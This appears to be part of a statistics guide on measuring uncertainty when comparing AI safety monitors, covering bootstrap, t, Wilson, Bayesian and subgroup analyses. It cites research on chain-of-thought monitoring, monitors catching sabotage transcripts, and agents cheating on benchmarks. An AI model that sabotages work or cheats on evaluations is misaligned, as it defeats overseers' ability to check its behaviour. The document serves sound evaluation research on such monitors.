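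*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) illustrates how much related models can reduce precision in monitoring research. It correlates how well twelve models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, with how well a monitor can predict properties of their behaviour from that reasoning. The twelve models come from eight developers, with three Qwens and three DeepSeeks among them. If results for models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, an average over the twelve would be as precise as one over eight unrelated models.

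Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which must exceed about 0.59 in magnitude to be significant with twelve independent models and about 0.74 with eight. On a test in which the monitor identifies the physics theorems a model uses, the correlation with avoiding a word was −0.55, which meets neither threshold. Among the other instructions, the highest correlation was 0.74, which is borderline with eight models. With the paper's rounded scores, the correlation for avoiding a word is −0.60 across all twelve models but shrinks to about −0.25 when we average the scores for each developer. Eight averages are too few to establish that the true correlation is weak, but the result clearly depends on how we count the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

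Van Deventer and colleagues rightly call their correlations descriptive. They computed their intervals by resampling the evaluation data while holding the twelve models fixed, so the intervals don't reflect how much the correlations would vary across different sets of twelve models.

Models in the same family aren't always similar, though. When told to reason in Spanish, Qwen3-32B almost never did (a score of 0.02), while two later Qwen models nearly always did (0.91 and 0.96). A comparison of monitors depends on how strongly monitor A's advantage over B is correlated between models in the same family, and that correlation could be high or close to zero. Three or four families are too few to estimate it well, so it is safer to report the result both with models as the units and with families as the units.

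### Whether models are a random sample

One argument for treating models as random is that most readers want to know which monitor to use on the next model. Few care about three particular models that their developers will soon replace. An analysis that treats the models as fixed can give a very narrow interval, and readers will apply it to new models even if the authors never said they should. Psychologists had the same problem when they treated the words in language experiments as fixed.

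However, researchers don't draw models at random. They choose models they can afford, and probes require access to activations, which usually means open models. The population is also unclear, since it would have to include models that don't exist yet and may be trained in new ways. With three models, the variance estimate is so unreliable that the interval may be too wide to inform any decision. And a company that deploys one model doesn't need results that generalize to a population of models.

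These objections make the random-effects interval less reliable, but they don't make the fixed-effects interval valid for new models. If the tested models resemble each other more than future models will resemble them, even the wider random-effects interval is too narrow. For claims about new models, it is best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty. For claims about the tested models, fixed effects are correct, and results for each model are more useful than an average.

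A study can report both the difference for each model and the standard deviation between models with little extra work. Each difference needs an interval that accounts for variation in items and responses, and the study can add a prediction interval if there are enough models to make one meaningful. With three models, the prediction interval extends almost five standard deviations either side of the mean (4.30 × √(4/3)), so an accurate summary is that A did better on all three and that nobody yet knows how far this result extends to other models.

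### One training run of a frontier model

A study of a frontier model usually has a single training run, which can still support a claim about that model. This is often the claim that matters for a deployment decision, because the company will deploy this model and not another one trained with the same recipe. The item calculations from the last section are then sufficient. If A and B are methods, the team can still train each monitor several times on the one model.

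Verma defends some single-seed results on similar grounds. One such result is how many drafted tokens a model accepts when a small helper writes ahead to speed it up. This number varied little between prompts and by 1.6 points between temperature settings, so Verma gives it a margin of 2 points without a second seed. This reasoning works for a property of a finished system, but stable results across prompts can't show that a second training run would give similar results. Verma therefore does not extend the defense to small accuracy gains from training or to claims that a method is stable across runs.

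Claims about the recipe require an estimate of the spread between training runs, which has to come from elsewhere, usually from smaller models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured this spread for one recipe on one Qwen model, and they say that applying it to other recipes and model families is an assumption. They also repeated only the fine-tuning. A developer can do the same with a frontier model by repeating the last stage of training several times from one pretrained model, but the estimate then leaves out variation from pretraining.

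Calculating how large the spread between runs would have to be to overturn the result can be more informative. In the example with 500 sabotage transcripts, A's advantage was 4 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points from the items. The interval for the recipe excludes zero only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 1.3 points. Five runs of a smaller model with a standard deviation of 1 point would not be enough to show this, because the true value for that model could be as high as 2.9 points. To be confident that the true value is below 1.3 points, the team would need an estimate under about 0.5 points from the five runs, and the frontier model would have to vary no more than the smaller one.

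A single run gives no prediction interval for the developer's next model, because variation between models can't be estimated from one value. The team therefore has to compare the monitors again on the new model before relying on the old ranking.

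## How should the confidence interval be computed?

A confidence interval accounts only for the sources of variation included in its calculation, so an interval computed by resampling only the items is too narrow for a claim about a training recipe or about models in general.

### What an interval covers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports an interval of this kind, 0.827 to 0.941, for a recall of 0.889. The study fine-tuned a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, on several data mixes with three seeds each. This recall is the average for one mix on 105 harmful requests that the protected model answers.

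This interval implies a standard error of 2.9 points. If recall also had a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds (an invented value), the average over three seeds would have a second standard error of 2.9 points, and the total standard error would be 4.1 points.

Some papers state which sources of variation their intervals leave out. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAER*, compared fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model with the original on 256 mathematics problems. They averaged three seeds within each problem, resampled the problems and described the intervals as "conditional on the realized seeds". *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) states that its intervals reflect only the choice of transcripts, not randomness in the monitor's verdicts, test data generation or labelling.

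Computing a separate interval for each monitor also isn't enough to tell which is better. In the Qwen3Guard study, the mix with a recall of 0.889 wrongly flagged 9.4% of 250 harmless prompts that contain words like "kill" (interval 6.3% to 13.1%), and a later mix flagged 4.8% (2.6% to 7.5%). The intervals overlap, but their widths imply standard errors of about 1.7 and 1.3 points. Even if the two estimates were independent, the 4.6-point difference would have a standard error of 2.1 points and would be significant. Both classifiers judged the same prompts, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points.

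Readers can't work out that correlation from two separate intervals, so a study should publish an interval for the difference. Each resample has to use the same items for both monitors, as in the misuse benchmark.

### Resampling runs and items

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new datasets from the existing one. It picks items at random with replacement until there are as many as before, so some items appear twice and others not at all. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, extended this to training runs with a method they call the multi-bootstrap. For two monitors that judge the same runs of a monitored model, it works as follows:

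1. Draw as many training runs as the study has, with replacement.
2. Draw as many items as the study has, with replacement, and use these items for every drawn run.
3. Calculate A's accuracy minus B's on the drawn items for each drawn run, and average over the runs.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

If A and B are training methods with unrelated runs, step 1 draws each method's runs separately, but both methods still share the same items. For AUROC, step 2 should draw positives and negatives separately. Sellam and colleagues proved that the procedure works for averages such as accuracy and conjecture that it also works for AUROC.

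One test used BERT, an older Google language model, trained 25 times with different seeds. It compared two ways of reducing gender bias, one applied after the original training and one applied from the beginning. The bias score measures how closely the model's reading of pronouns follows the real share of women and men in 60 occupations. The score was 0.256 with the first method and 0.192 with the second. Resampling both seeds and occupations gave a one-sided p-value of 0.132 for this difference. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, which would have suggested a clear improvement because it ignores the uncertainty from the choice of occupations.

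A hierarchical bootstrap resamples levels that are nested in one another. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) draws items from the dataset, then draws from the chains of thought that the model wrote for each item. The resulting standard error supports a claim about the tested model only, because the bootstrap does not resample training runs or models.

Resampling the inner level, such as the responses to each item, can also overstate the standard error. Each item's average already reflects the randomness of its responses, and resampling them adds some of that randomness again. Suppose the variance between items is 1/9, the variance between responses to one item is 1/6, and each item has five responses. The standard error is then about 9% too large. When training has several nested stages, Sellam and colleagues average over the inner runs instead of resampling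 them.

Each resample should repeat every step that depends on the data, including the choice of threshold. The misuse benchmark chooses each monitor's threshold again in every resample, keeping the false positive rate at or below 10%. For one monitor, no threshold met this limit in 12% of the resamples. The benchmark counts those as zero recall, so the lower end of that monitor's interval is zero. The chain-of-thought study also repeats its selection of cases, but it leaves out resamples that produce no score and reports no result when more than 10% of resamples are left out. The two conventions measure slightly different things, so a paper needs to say which one it uses.

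### Why the bootstrap fails with three runs

Suppose A's advantage over B is 6, 4 and 2 points in three training runs, and there are so many items that they add almost no uncertainty. Resampling three runs with replacement gives only 10 distinct resamples. The lowest average comes from drawing the third run all three times, which happens in 1 of 27 draws, or 3.7%. The highest average is equally likely. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest value to the highest, here from 2 to 6 points.

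The true average lies outside the range from the lowest run to the highest whenever all three runs are above it or all three are below it. For a symmetric distribution, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

The first error is that the bootstrap measures the spread around the average of the observed runs, which are closer to their own average than to the true one. This multiplies the standard error by √((R − 1)/R) for R runs, making it 18% too small for three runs. The second error is using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier. The table gives the coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, for normally distributed differences between runs.

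| Runs | Distinct resamples | Shortfall in the bootstrap standard error | Coverage with 1.96 bootstrap standard errors | Coverage with 1.96 ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 18% | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 126 | 11% | 85% | 88% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 5% | 90% | 92% |

With few items, a second error can offset the first. Resampling runs and items together counts the residual variance more than twice, which widens the interval. With the variance components from the illustrative study, three runs of one model, and 500 items, the expected bootstrap standard error is 2.09 points, close to the true 2.11. With 5,000 items, the residual variance is too small to offset the first error, and the bootstrap gives about 1.5 points instead of 1.8. The multiplier is wrong in both cases.

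This is consistent with the proof by Sellam and colleagues, which requires large numbers of both seeds and items. They had 25 seeds, for which the shortfall is only 2%.

### A t interval on the differences between runs

The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, A's accuracy minus B's, and use the t multiplier from the previous section. For three runs with advantages of 6, 4 and 2 points, the mean is 4 and the standard error is 2/√3, or 1.15. With a multiplier of 4.30, the interval runs from −1.0 to 9.0 points, which includes zero, although the bootstrap interval from the same data did not.

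If the runs are independent and their differences are roughly normal, the t-interval has 95% coverage with three runs as well as with ten, and it needs no prior. It is wider with fewer runs, extending 2.5 standard deviations to either side with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

To cover new items as well, the interval must include the standard error from the choice of items. If that is 1 point, the combined standard error is √(1.15² + 1²), or 1.53. Keeping the multiplier for three runs gives a cautious interval, from −2.6 to 10.6. Statistical software often uses Satterthwaite's approximation instead, which chooses the multiplier according to how precisely each part of the variance is known. Here it gives 0.3 to 7.7, which is narrower than the interval without any item error. Adding a source of error can't make the estimate more certain, so the approximation is unreliable with so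 few runs.

### Logistic mixed models

Analysts can also fit a mixed model to the individual verdicts. Because each verdict is either right or wrong, the usual choice is a logistic model, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that a verdict is right. In lme4, a suitable model for several runs of one monitored model is

`correct ~ monitor + (monitor|item) + (monitor|run) + (1|item:run)`

The first two bracketed terms let A's advantage differ between items and between runs. The last represents the difficulty of the individual transcript, which is the same for both monitors. Writing `(1|run)` instead of `(monitor|run)` would force A's advantage to be the same in every run, and the interval would again describe only the observed runs.

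The model assumes that these effects follow normal distributions on the log-odds scale. The result also needs to be converted to accuracy, because the same change in log-odds can produce different changes in accuracy. For example, a change from 85% to 88% is the same size in log-odds as a change from 50% to about 56%.

Mixed models handle missing data and several sources of variation well, but they can't make up for a lack of runs. With the illustrative components, three runs and 500 items, an analysis of variance would estimate the seed component as zero or less in about one study in six. A mixed model is also prone to estimating it as zero, and its interval then reflects only the variation between items. The usual interval for a logistic mixed model also multiplies the standard error by 1.96, so even with an accurate variance estimate, its coverage would be near the values in the last column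 of the table. Ten runs are about the minimum for relying on this interval without a correction.

### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian version of the same model adds a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. This gives a posterior distribution, whose middle 95% is called a credible interval. A credible interval has a more direct interpretation than a confidence interval because, given the model and the prior, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside it.

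*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind, developed at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for evaluations with nested data, including tests of agents. It uses generalised linear models, which include logistic models. UK AISI adds that such a model can assess the quality of automated graders while it estimates performance. For monitors, one analysis could therefore include variation between the judges that supply the labels.

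With few runs, the prior for the standard deviation between runs largely determines the width of the interval. The table below shows this for an average advantage of 4 points and an observed standard deviation of 2, again ignoring item error. Both Bayesian rows use a flat prior for the average advantage and a half-normal prior for the standard deviation. With a scale of 1 point, the prior probability that the standard deviation is below 1 point is 68%.

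| Method | Interval from 3 runs | Interval from 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 2.0 to 6.0 | about 2.8 to 5.2 |
| t interval | −1.0 to 9.0 | 2.6 to 5.4 |
| Bayesian, prior scale 1 point | 2.0 to 6.0 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| Bayesian, prior scale 10 points | −2.4 to 10.4 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

With three runs, the choice between two defensible priors determines whether the interval includes zero, but with ten runs it hardly matters. A narrow prior is legitimate if it comes from earlier training runs of similar models, and is then the best way to use that information. Without such evidence, the interval is narrow mostly because of the analyst's assumption. A study with fewer than ten runs should therefore report the result under at least two priors.

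*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, whose models are part of the HiBayES software, compared these methods with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. The bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially between data regimes. On a benchmark for agents, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the regime. This stability is an advantage, but it doesn't by itself show that 95% of the intervals contain the true value. Even a wrong prior makes estimates more stable, because it pulls them towards the same value each time.

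*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the software library evalstats, uses confidence intervals even though it considers Bayesian inference more principled for small studies. It also reports that its intervals for repeated runs have not been validated.

### Small test sets

The normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), can also fail when there are too few items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true accuracies and generated 200 datasets from each accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on this approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of the intended coverage, but Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals came close to it.

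The comparison slightly favours the Bayesian method because the simulation draws the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which is also the Bayesian interval's prior. The interval's average coverage is therefore correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions in an appendix. The Wilson interval performs well without this advantage, which supports their recommendation.

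The normal and bootstrap intervals fail worst when rates are near 0% or 100%, as they are for good monitors. If a monitor makes no errors, both intervals have zero width. In the Qwen3Guard study, one mix let through none of 88 harmful requests, and the reported interval for the leak rate was 0.000 to 0.000. An exact interval for 0 out of 88 extends to about 4%.

The interval for a paired difference can also have zero width. If two monitors disagree on 5% of items, a test with 20 items has a 36% chance of containing no disagreements.

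Small samples are harder to handle when items are grouped. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's correction for items from the same source gave intervals with the wrong coverage when there were few questions. They recommend Bayesian models for this case because simple alternatives like the Wilson interval aren't available.

Software checks may not reveal a coverage error of 2.5 points. Chandrahas validated the bootstrap intervals in evalci with 200 simulated trials, which estimate coverage with a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish 92.5% coverage from 95%. But in a study with 100 items and three training runs, bootstrapping the runs is a larger problem, since it lowers coverage by 20 points, compared with 2.5 points from having too few items.

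### Matching the interval to the claim

The number of runs in the table is a rough guide. In every row, the analyst has to keep items from the same scenario together when resampling.

| Claim about A and B | Design | Suitable interval | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finished monitors on one trained model | One run, several hundred items or more | Paired bootstrap over items, or DeLong's method for AUROC | Other training runs and models |
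| The same | One run, few items or few disagreements | Exact or Bayesian interval for paired verdicts | Other training runs and models |
| The same | One run, several responses per item | Average the responses, then bootstrap over items | Other training runs and models |
| One recipe for the monitored model | 3 to 10 runs, both monitors on each | t interval on the differences between runs, plus an item term | Other recipes |
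| The same | 20 runs or more | Multi-bootstrap or logistic mixed model | Other recipes |
| Two methods for training monitors, on one trained model | 3 to 10 separate runs per method | Two-sample t interval, plus an item term | Other monitored models |
| A new method against one published score | Several runs of the new method only | t interval for the new method, plus an item term, with the old score marked as fixed | Variation in the old method |
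| Models in general | 3 to 10 models | t interval on the averages for each model, plus an item term, or a Bayesian hierarchical model under several priors | Kinds of model unlike those tested |

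## What can be concluded about a subgroup?

The intervals discussed so far describe averages over a whole evaluation. A monitor with a good average can still miss most sabotage in one language or on one monitored model, so developers also want results for subgroups. Even a large evaluation can have few items in each subgroup. If a test set has 6,000 positive transcripts spread evenly over five monitored models, six kinds of misbehaviour and ten languages, it has 600 transcripts per language, 100 for each kind of misbehaviour in one language, and only 20 for each combination of language, misbehaviour and model.

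Samples in published evaluations shrink just as quickly when divided into subgroups. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) examined 4,134 chatbot responses for comfort given in place of the help the user wanted, but it tested each of 18 models on only 35 to 65 scenarios of each type. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 3,810 successful agent runs for cheating. It compared successive models only on tasks that all of them had solved, which left 49 tasks for one comparison of Anthropic models.

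Even a very large test set can have too few cases to compare models within narrow subgroups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using 50,650 test patients. Three quarters of the subgroups defined by one characteristic, such as age group, were large enough for the comparison. The share fell to 31% for subgroups defined by two characteristics and to zero for those defined by three.

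### Intervals for a single rate

The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, works badly for small subgroups. For a monitor that catches 18 of 20 positives, it runs from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true rate that a significance test at the 5% level would not reject. The test calculates the standard error from the rate being tested instead of the observed one. If the monitor catches x of n positives, p is x/n and z is 1.96, the interval is

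(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√n/(n + z²) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

For 18 of 20, the first term is 19.92/23.84, or 0.836, and the second is 0.368 × 0.372, or 0.137, so the interval runs from 70% to 97%. For 180 of 200, the same calculation gives an interval of 85% to 93%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the usual interval can also fail in large samples if the rate is low. At a true rate of 0.5%, a plausible false positive rate for a monitor, the 95% interval's coverage is 94.5% with 591 items but 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because, with 592 items, the interval for one false alarm ends just below 0.5%, and one false alarm is a common result at that rate. For up to 40 items, they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. For larger samples, they prefer a simpler interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two successes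 and two failures to the data and then using the usual formula.

Exact intervals, also called Clopper–Pearson intervals, are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. The lower limit is the true rate that would produce a result at least as high as the observed one 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate that would produce a result at least as low 2.5% of the time. For 18 of 20, the interval is 68% to 99%. Coverage is never below 95%, but it can be much higher, which makes the intervals wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative". The extra width is acceptable when a safety claim needs a guaranteed error rate.

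When a monitor makes no errors in n items, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3/n. This approximates the exact limit, which is the error rate p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With no errors in 100 items, the error rate could be as high as about 3%, and with none in 20 items, about 14%. These are exact one-sided limits; the two-sided exact interval for 100 items ends at 3.6%. The rule also works for subgroups, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that never occurred in a given age group during drug trials.

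In an example from AI evaluation, Luo and colleagues' automated judges agreed with human labels on all 31 runs in a validation sample, which is still consistent with a disagreement rate of about 9%. Two people had labelled 39 runs, and the sample included only the 31 on which they agreed, so it probably leaves out the hardest cases.

OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits any result based on fewer than three positives. Intervention tests have a separate rule, based on the share of problems where the intervention had an effect. With exactly three positives, recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The 95% Wilson interval is 44% to 100% if the monitor catches all three and 21% to 94% if it catches two.

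The rule removes meaningless results, such as recall without any positives, but a result that passes it can still be almost uninformative. Estimating a recall near 90% to within about 10 percentage points takes around 40 positives. In a comparison across models, the rule also tends to remove results for the best-behaved models, because a model that rarely misbehaves produces few positives.

### Shared scenarios and a single training run

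All these intervals assume independent items. Suppose the 20 transcripts are five variants of each of four scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect then reduces the effective sample size to about 11, and the Wilson interval for a recall of 90% widens from 70–97% to 61–98%. The correlation may well be higher here than in a comparison between monitors, where difficulty that affects both monitors cancels out.

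Pooling several models causes the same problem. Ariel and Laban report that four models they class as mid-tier failed on 8.8% of the scenarios designed to provoke the error, with a Wilson interval of 6.7% to 11.6%. This interval treats 520 responses as independent. But GPT-4o-mini failed on 32.3% of its scenarios and the other three models on at most 2.3%, so none of the four has a rate inside the interval. For a claim about mid-tier models in general, a t interval on the four rates extends from zero to about 34%. This interval is also only a rough guide, because one rate is so far from the rest.

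If all the transcripts come from one training run of the monitored model, a subgroup's interval is too narrow for a claim about the training recipe, as is the interval for the whole evaluation. Variation between runs could easily be larger in a subgroup than overall, because gains in one subgroup and losses in another partly cancel in the overall average.

### Accuracy, a lead, and a difference between leads

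We can ask three separate questions about a subgroup: how accurate monitor A is in Hindi, whether A beats B in Hindi, and whether A's lead over B differs between Hindi and English. A Wilson interval for one monitor's accuracy applies only to the first.

Testing whether A beats B in Hindi requires a paired comparison on the Hindi items, and the earlier sample sizes apply to each subgroup separately. If the monitors disagree on 12% of items, detecting a 3-point lead takes about 1,050 items in each language of interest. In a subgroup of 20 items, we would expect two or three disagreements, and the exact McNemar test can't be significant with fewer than six. For the same reason, three positives are too few to show that one monitor has higher recall.

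Statisticians call a difference between leads an interaction, and detecting one takes even more data. Suppose the 1,050 items are half English and half Hindi. The overall lead has a standard error of 1.07 points. Each language has half the items, so its lead has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1.5 points. Subtracting one lead from the other adds their variances, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again, to 2.1 points, twice that of the overall lead. Detecting a difference as large as the overall lead therefore takes four times as many items, about 4,200, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many, about 16,700.

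The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) proposes, as a sensible default, assuming that the difference in effect between two groups is half the size of the average effect. For example, an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other is fairly stable across groups, with an average of 20 and a difference of 10. A study with 80% power to detect that average has only about 10% power to detect the difference.

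The default may be too pessimistic for monitors. If monitor A leads by 6 points in English and not at all in Hindi, its average lead is 3 points and the difference between the leads is 6, so the original 1,050 items are enough. A lead could vary this much between subgroups when the monitors use different evidence. In the code-change experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, one monitor led clearly on a Qwen model and trailed slightly on a Gemma model, so the difference between its leads was more than twice their average.

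Large interactions can show up even in small subgroups. Ariel and Laban found that GPT-4o-mini failed on 52% of requests with a practical obstacle and no sign of distress, but on 12% of those with an obstacle and signs of distress. Mistral 7B showed the opposite pattern, failing on 6% without signs of distress and 20% with them. A mixed model with a random effect for each scenario gave very strong evidence that the pattern differs between models.

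Comparing A's lead in two subgroups takes more items when the subgroups are unequal in size. If only 10% of the items are in Hindi and the rest are in English, detecting a difference between A's leads in the two languages takes about 11 times as many items as detecting an overall lead of the same size. Translated items can reduce this number. When every Hindi item is a translation of an English one, the analyst can subtract A's advantage on one version from its advantage on the other, which cancels out anything that favours A in both languages.

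Researchers often compare significance levels instead of testing the difference. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this among the reasons why so many studies appear to find interactions. Suppose A leads by 4 points in English and 1 point in Hindi, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The lead is significant in English and not in Hindi, but the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 2.1 and a p-value of 0.16. Comparing significance levels can suggest a difference even when the true leads are identical. With a true lead of 3 points in both languages and 525 items in each, each test has a power of about 51%, so exactly one of the two leads would be significant in about half of such studies.

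A non-significant test of the difference doesn't establish that A's lead is the same in every subgroup. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such tests can give a false sense of consistency, because trials rarely have enough patients for them. The interval for the difference is more useful. In the example it runs from about −1 to 7 points, so A's lead could be the same in both languages or much larger in English.

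### Testing many subgroups

If A and B are equally accurate in each of 20 subgroups, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In the evaluation with 300 combinations of model, misbehaviour and language, we would expect about 15 false findings if each test had an error rate of exactly 5%.

Tests that share items or training runs are not independent. This usually lowers the probability of at least one false finding, but when false findings do occur, they tend to occur together. If one training run of the monitored model happens to favour A, A may win in all ten languages because of that single chance event.

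Holm's correction limits the probability of even one false finding to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. This works however the tests depend on one another. False-discovery corrections instead limit the expected share of false findings among all findings. The most common one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares the kth smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/20. It counts as findings the largest p-value within its limit and all smaller ones. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence.

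The table applies both corrections to the five smallest of 20 invented p-values. The other fifteen are above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Without correction there are five findings. Four remain after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and one after Holm. Holm suits a few comparisons that will each support a firm claim, and Ariel and Laban used it for four comparisons of an older model with a newer one from the same developer. A false-discovery correction such as Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a team that screens many subgroups for possible weaknesses and will retest the suspicious ones, because missing a weak subgroup is worse than rechecking a sound one. Strict corrections also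 require more data. Keeping 80% power at a significance level of 0.05/20 takes about 1.9 times as many items per subgroup as at 0.05.

Neither correction helps if the individual p-values are wrong, and in small subgroups they often are. Adu Bonsu simulated subgroups of 25 patients in which the two models had equal AUROCs. The procedure found a difference in 60.6% of simulations, about twice the 29.2% that large-sample theory predicted. The two rates were closer in subgroups of about 200 patients or more.

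In the real data, nine of the 158 subgroups had a difference in AUROC distinguishable from a minimum of 0.05, and only one of the nine was large enough for adequate power. The subgroup with the highest vulnerability score, which combines this difference with the death rate, was heart patients aged 80 and over, with 581 people. None of the 158 met all the criteria for high priority, even before the correction for multiple tests. The order of the subgroups also depended heavily on which data were used, as their scores in the test data had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the differences in AUROC in separate validation data.

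Adu Bonsu named all 158 subgroups in advance, so the number of tests was known. If researchers notice a subgroup while browsing the results, nobody knows how many others they would have reported if those had looked interesting, so they can't correct for the number of tests. According to *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, no significance test is reliable in this situation. The guide recommends a small number of subgroups, documented before anyone examines the data and ideally with a predicted direction.

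Medical researchers have had such advice for decades and have often ignored it. Surveys cited in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* found that between 6% and 43% of trials reported a formal test of interaction, depending on the period. An unplanned finding can still justify collecting new data. If A seems to fail on sabotage in Hindi, the team can write new Hindi items and test that one hypothesis at the ordinary 5% level.

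### Partial pooling

Treating every subgroup separately gives noisy estimates, and using the overall average for all of them ignores real differences. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = w × subgroup result + (1 − w) × overall average, with w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the subgroup's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values between subgroups. The weight w is close to 1 when the subgroup has a lot of data or the true values vary widely between subgroups. To estimate τ², the analyst subtracts the average SE² from the variance of the observed results. If the observed recalls of ten languages have a variance of 70 and each has an SE² of 45 (in squared percentage points), the estimate of τ² is 70 − 45 = 25, so τ is 5 percentage points.

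Suppose the overall recall is 80% and the monitor catches 18 of 20 positives (90%) in one language. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or 6.7 points, so w is 25/(25 + 45), or 0.36. The pooled estimate is 0.36 × 90% + 0.64 × 80%, or about 84%. With 180 of 200, w would be 0.85 and the estimate 88%. If the monitor caught all 20, this formula would give a standard error of zero, so w would be 1 and there would be no pooling. The analyst should then calculate the standard error from the overall recall, or fit a Bayesian hierarchical model to the counts.

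Pooling can hide a subgroup in which the monitor really is weak, which is the serious objection to it. If the monitor catches 10 of 20 cases of sabotage in Hindi, the standard error is 11.2 points and w is 0.17, so the pooled estimate of recall is 75%. A reader would see recall slightly below average, although the monitor missed half of the sabotage. Pooling moves the estimates for the subgroups with the least data furthest towards the average. These are often rare languages or unusual kinds of misbehaviour, where a weakness is most likely to have gone unnoticed.

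One argument for pooling is that the raw 50% is probably too low. Among many subgroups, the one with the worst result on 20 items is usually both weaker than average and unlucky, and pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average over all subgroups. This argument depends on the assumption that the subgroups differ only by random variation. With τ at 5 points and a normal distribution, a true recall of 50% would be six standard deviations below the mean, which is practically impossible under the model. But if the monitor's training data contained almost no Hindi, a recall of 50% is quite possible and the assumption is wrong.

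Analysts can make the assumption more realistic by pooling Hindi only with other languages that are rare in the training data, or by using a distribution with heavier tails, which pulls extreme results less strongly toward the mean. Adu Bonsu pools only within one kind of category, such as age groups with other age groups. Analysts still need to publish the raw count and its interval next to the pooled estimate. For a raw count of 10 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 30% to 70%, which excludes the overall recall of 80%.

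A pooled estimate is a reasonable best guess for ranking many subgroups, but a poor basis for declaring one of them safe. If a subgroup's raw interval includes an unacceptable recall, the team needs more items from that subgroup. If the monitor caught 100 out of 200, for example, the weight w on the subgroup's own data would rise to 0.67 and the pooled estimate would fall to 60%, which would reveal the weakness.

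## How can a small study mislead?

Small samples give noisy estimates. Researchers usually report the significant differences and keep the probe that scored best, and both habits favour estimates that are too high by chance.

### Exaggerated differences and wrong signs

In the example with 500 sabotage transcripts, the standard error was 1.5 points, so A's lead over B had to be at least 3 points to be significant. If A's true lead is only 1.5 points, any significant lead measured for A will be at least twice the true one.

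Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show how to calculate the size of this problem. Let D be the true difference divided by the standard error, and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A result is significant above 1.96 or below −1.96, so

power = [1 − Φ(1.96 − D)] + Φ(−1.96 − D)

The first term is the probability of a significant result in the right direction, and the second is the probability of one in the wrong direction. For D = 1 they are 0.1685 and 0.0015, and their sum, the power, is 17%. Dividing the second term by the power gives the share of significant results with the wrong sign, here 0.9%.

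The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true difference. Gelman and Carlin find it by simulation, but for a normal distribution there is also a formula. With φ for the height of the normal curve, the average size in standard errors is

{D[1 − Φ(1.96 − D)] + φ(1.96 − D) − DΦ(−1.96 − D) + φ(1.96 + D)} / power

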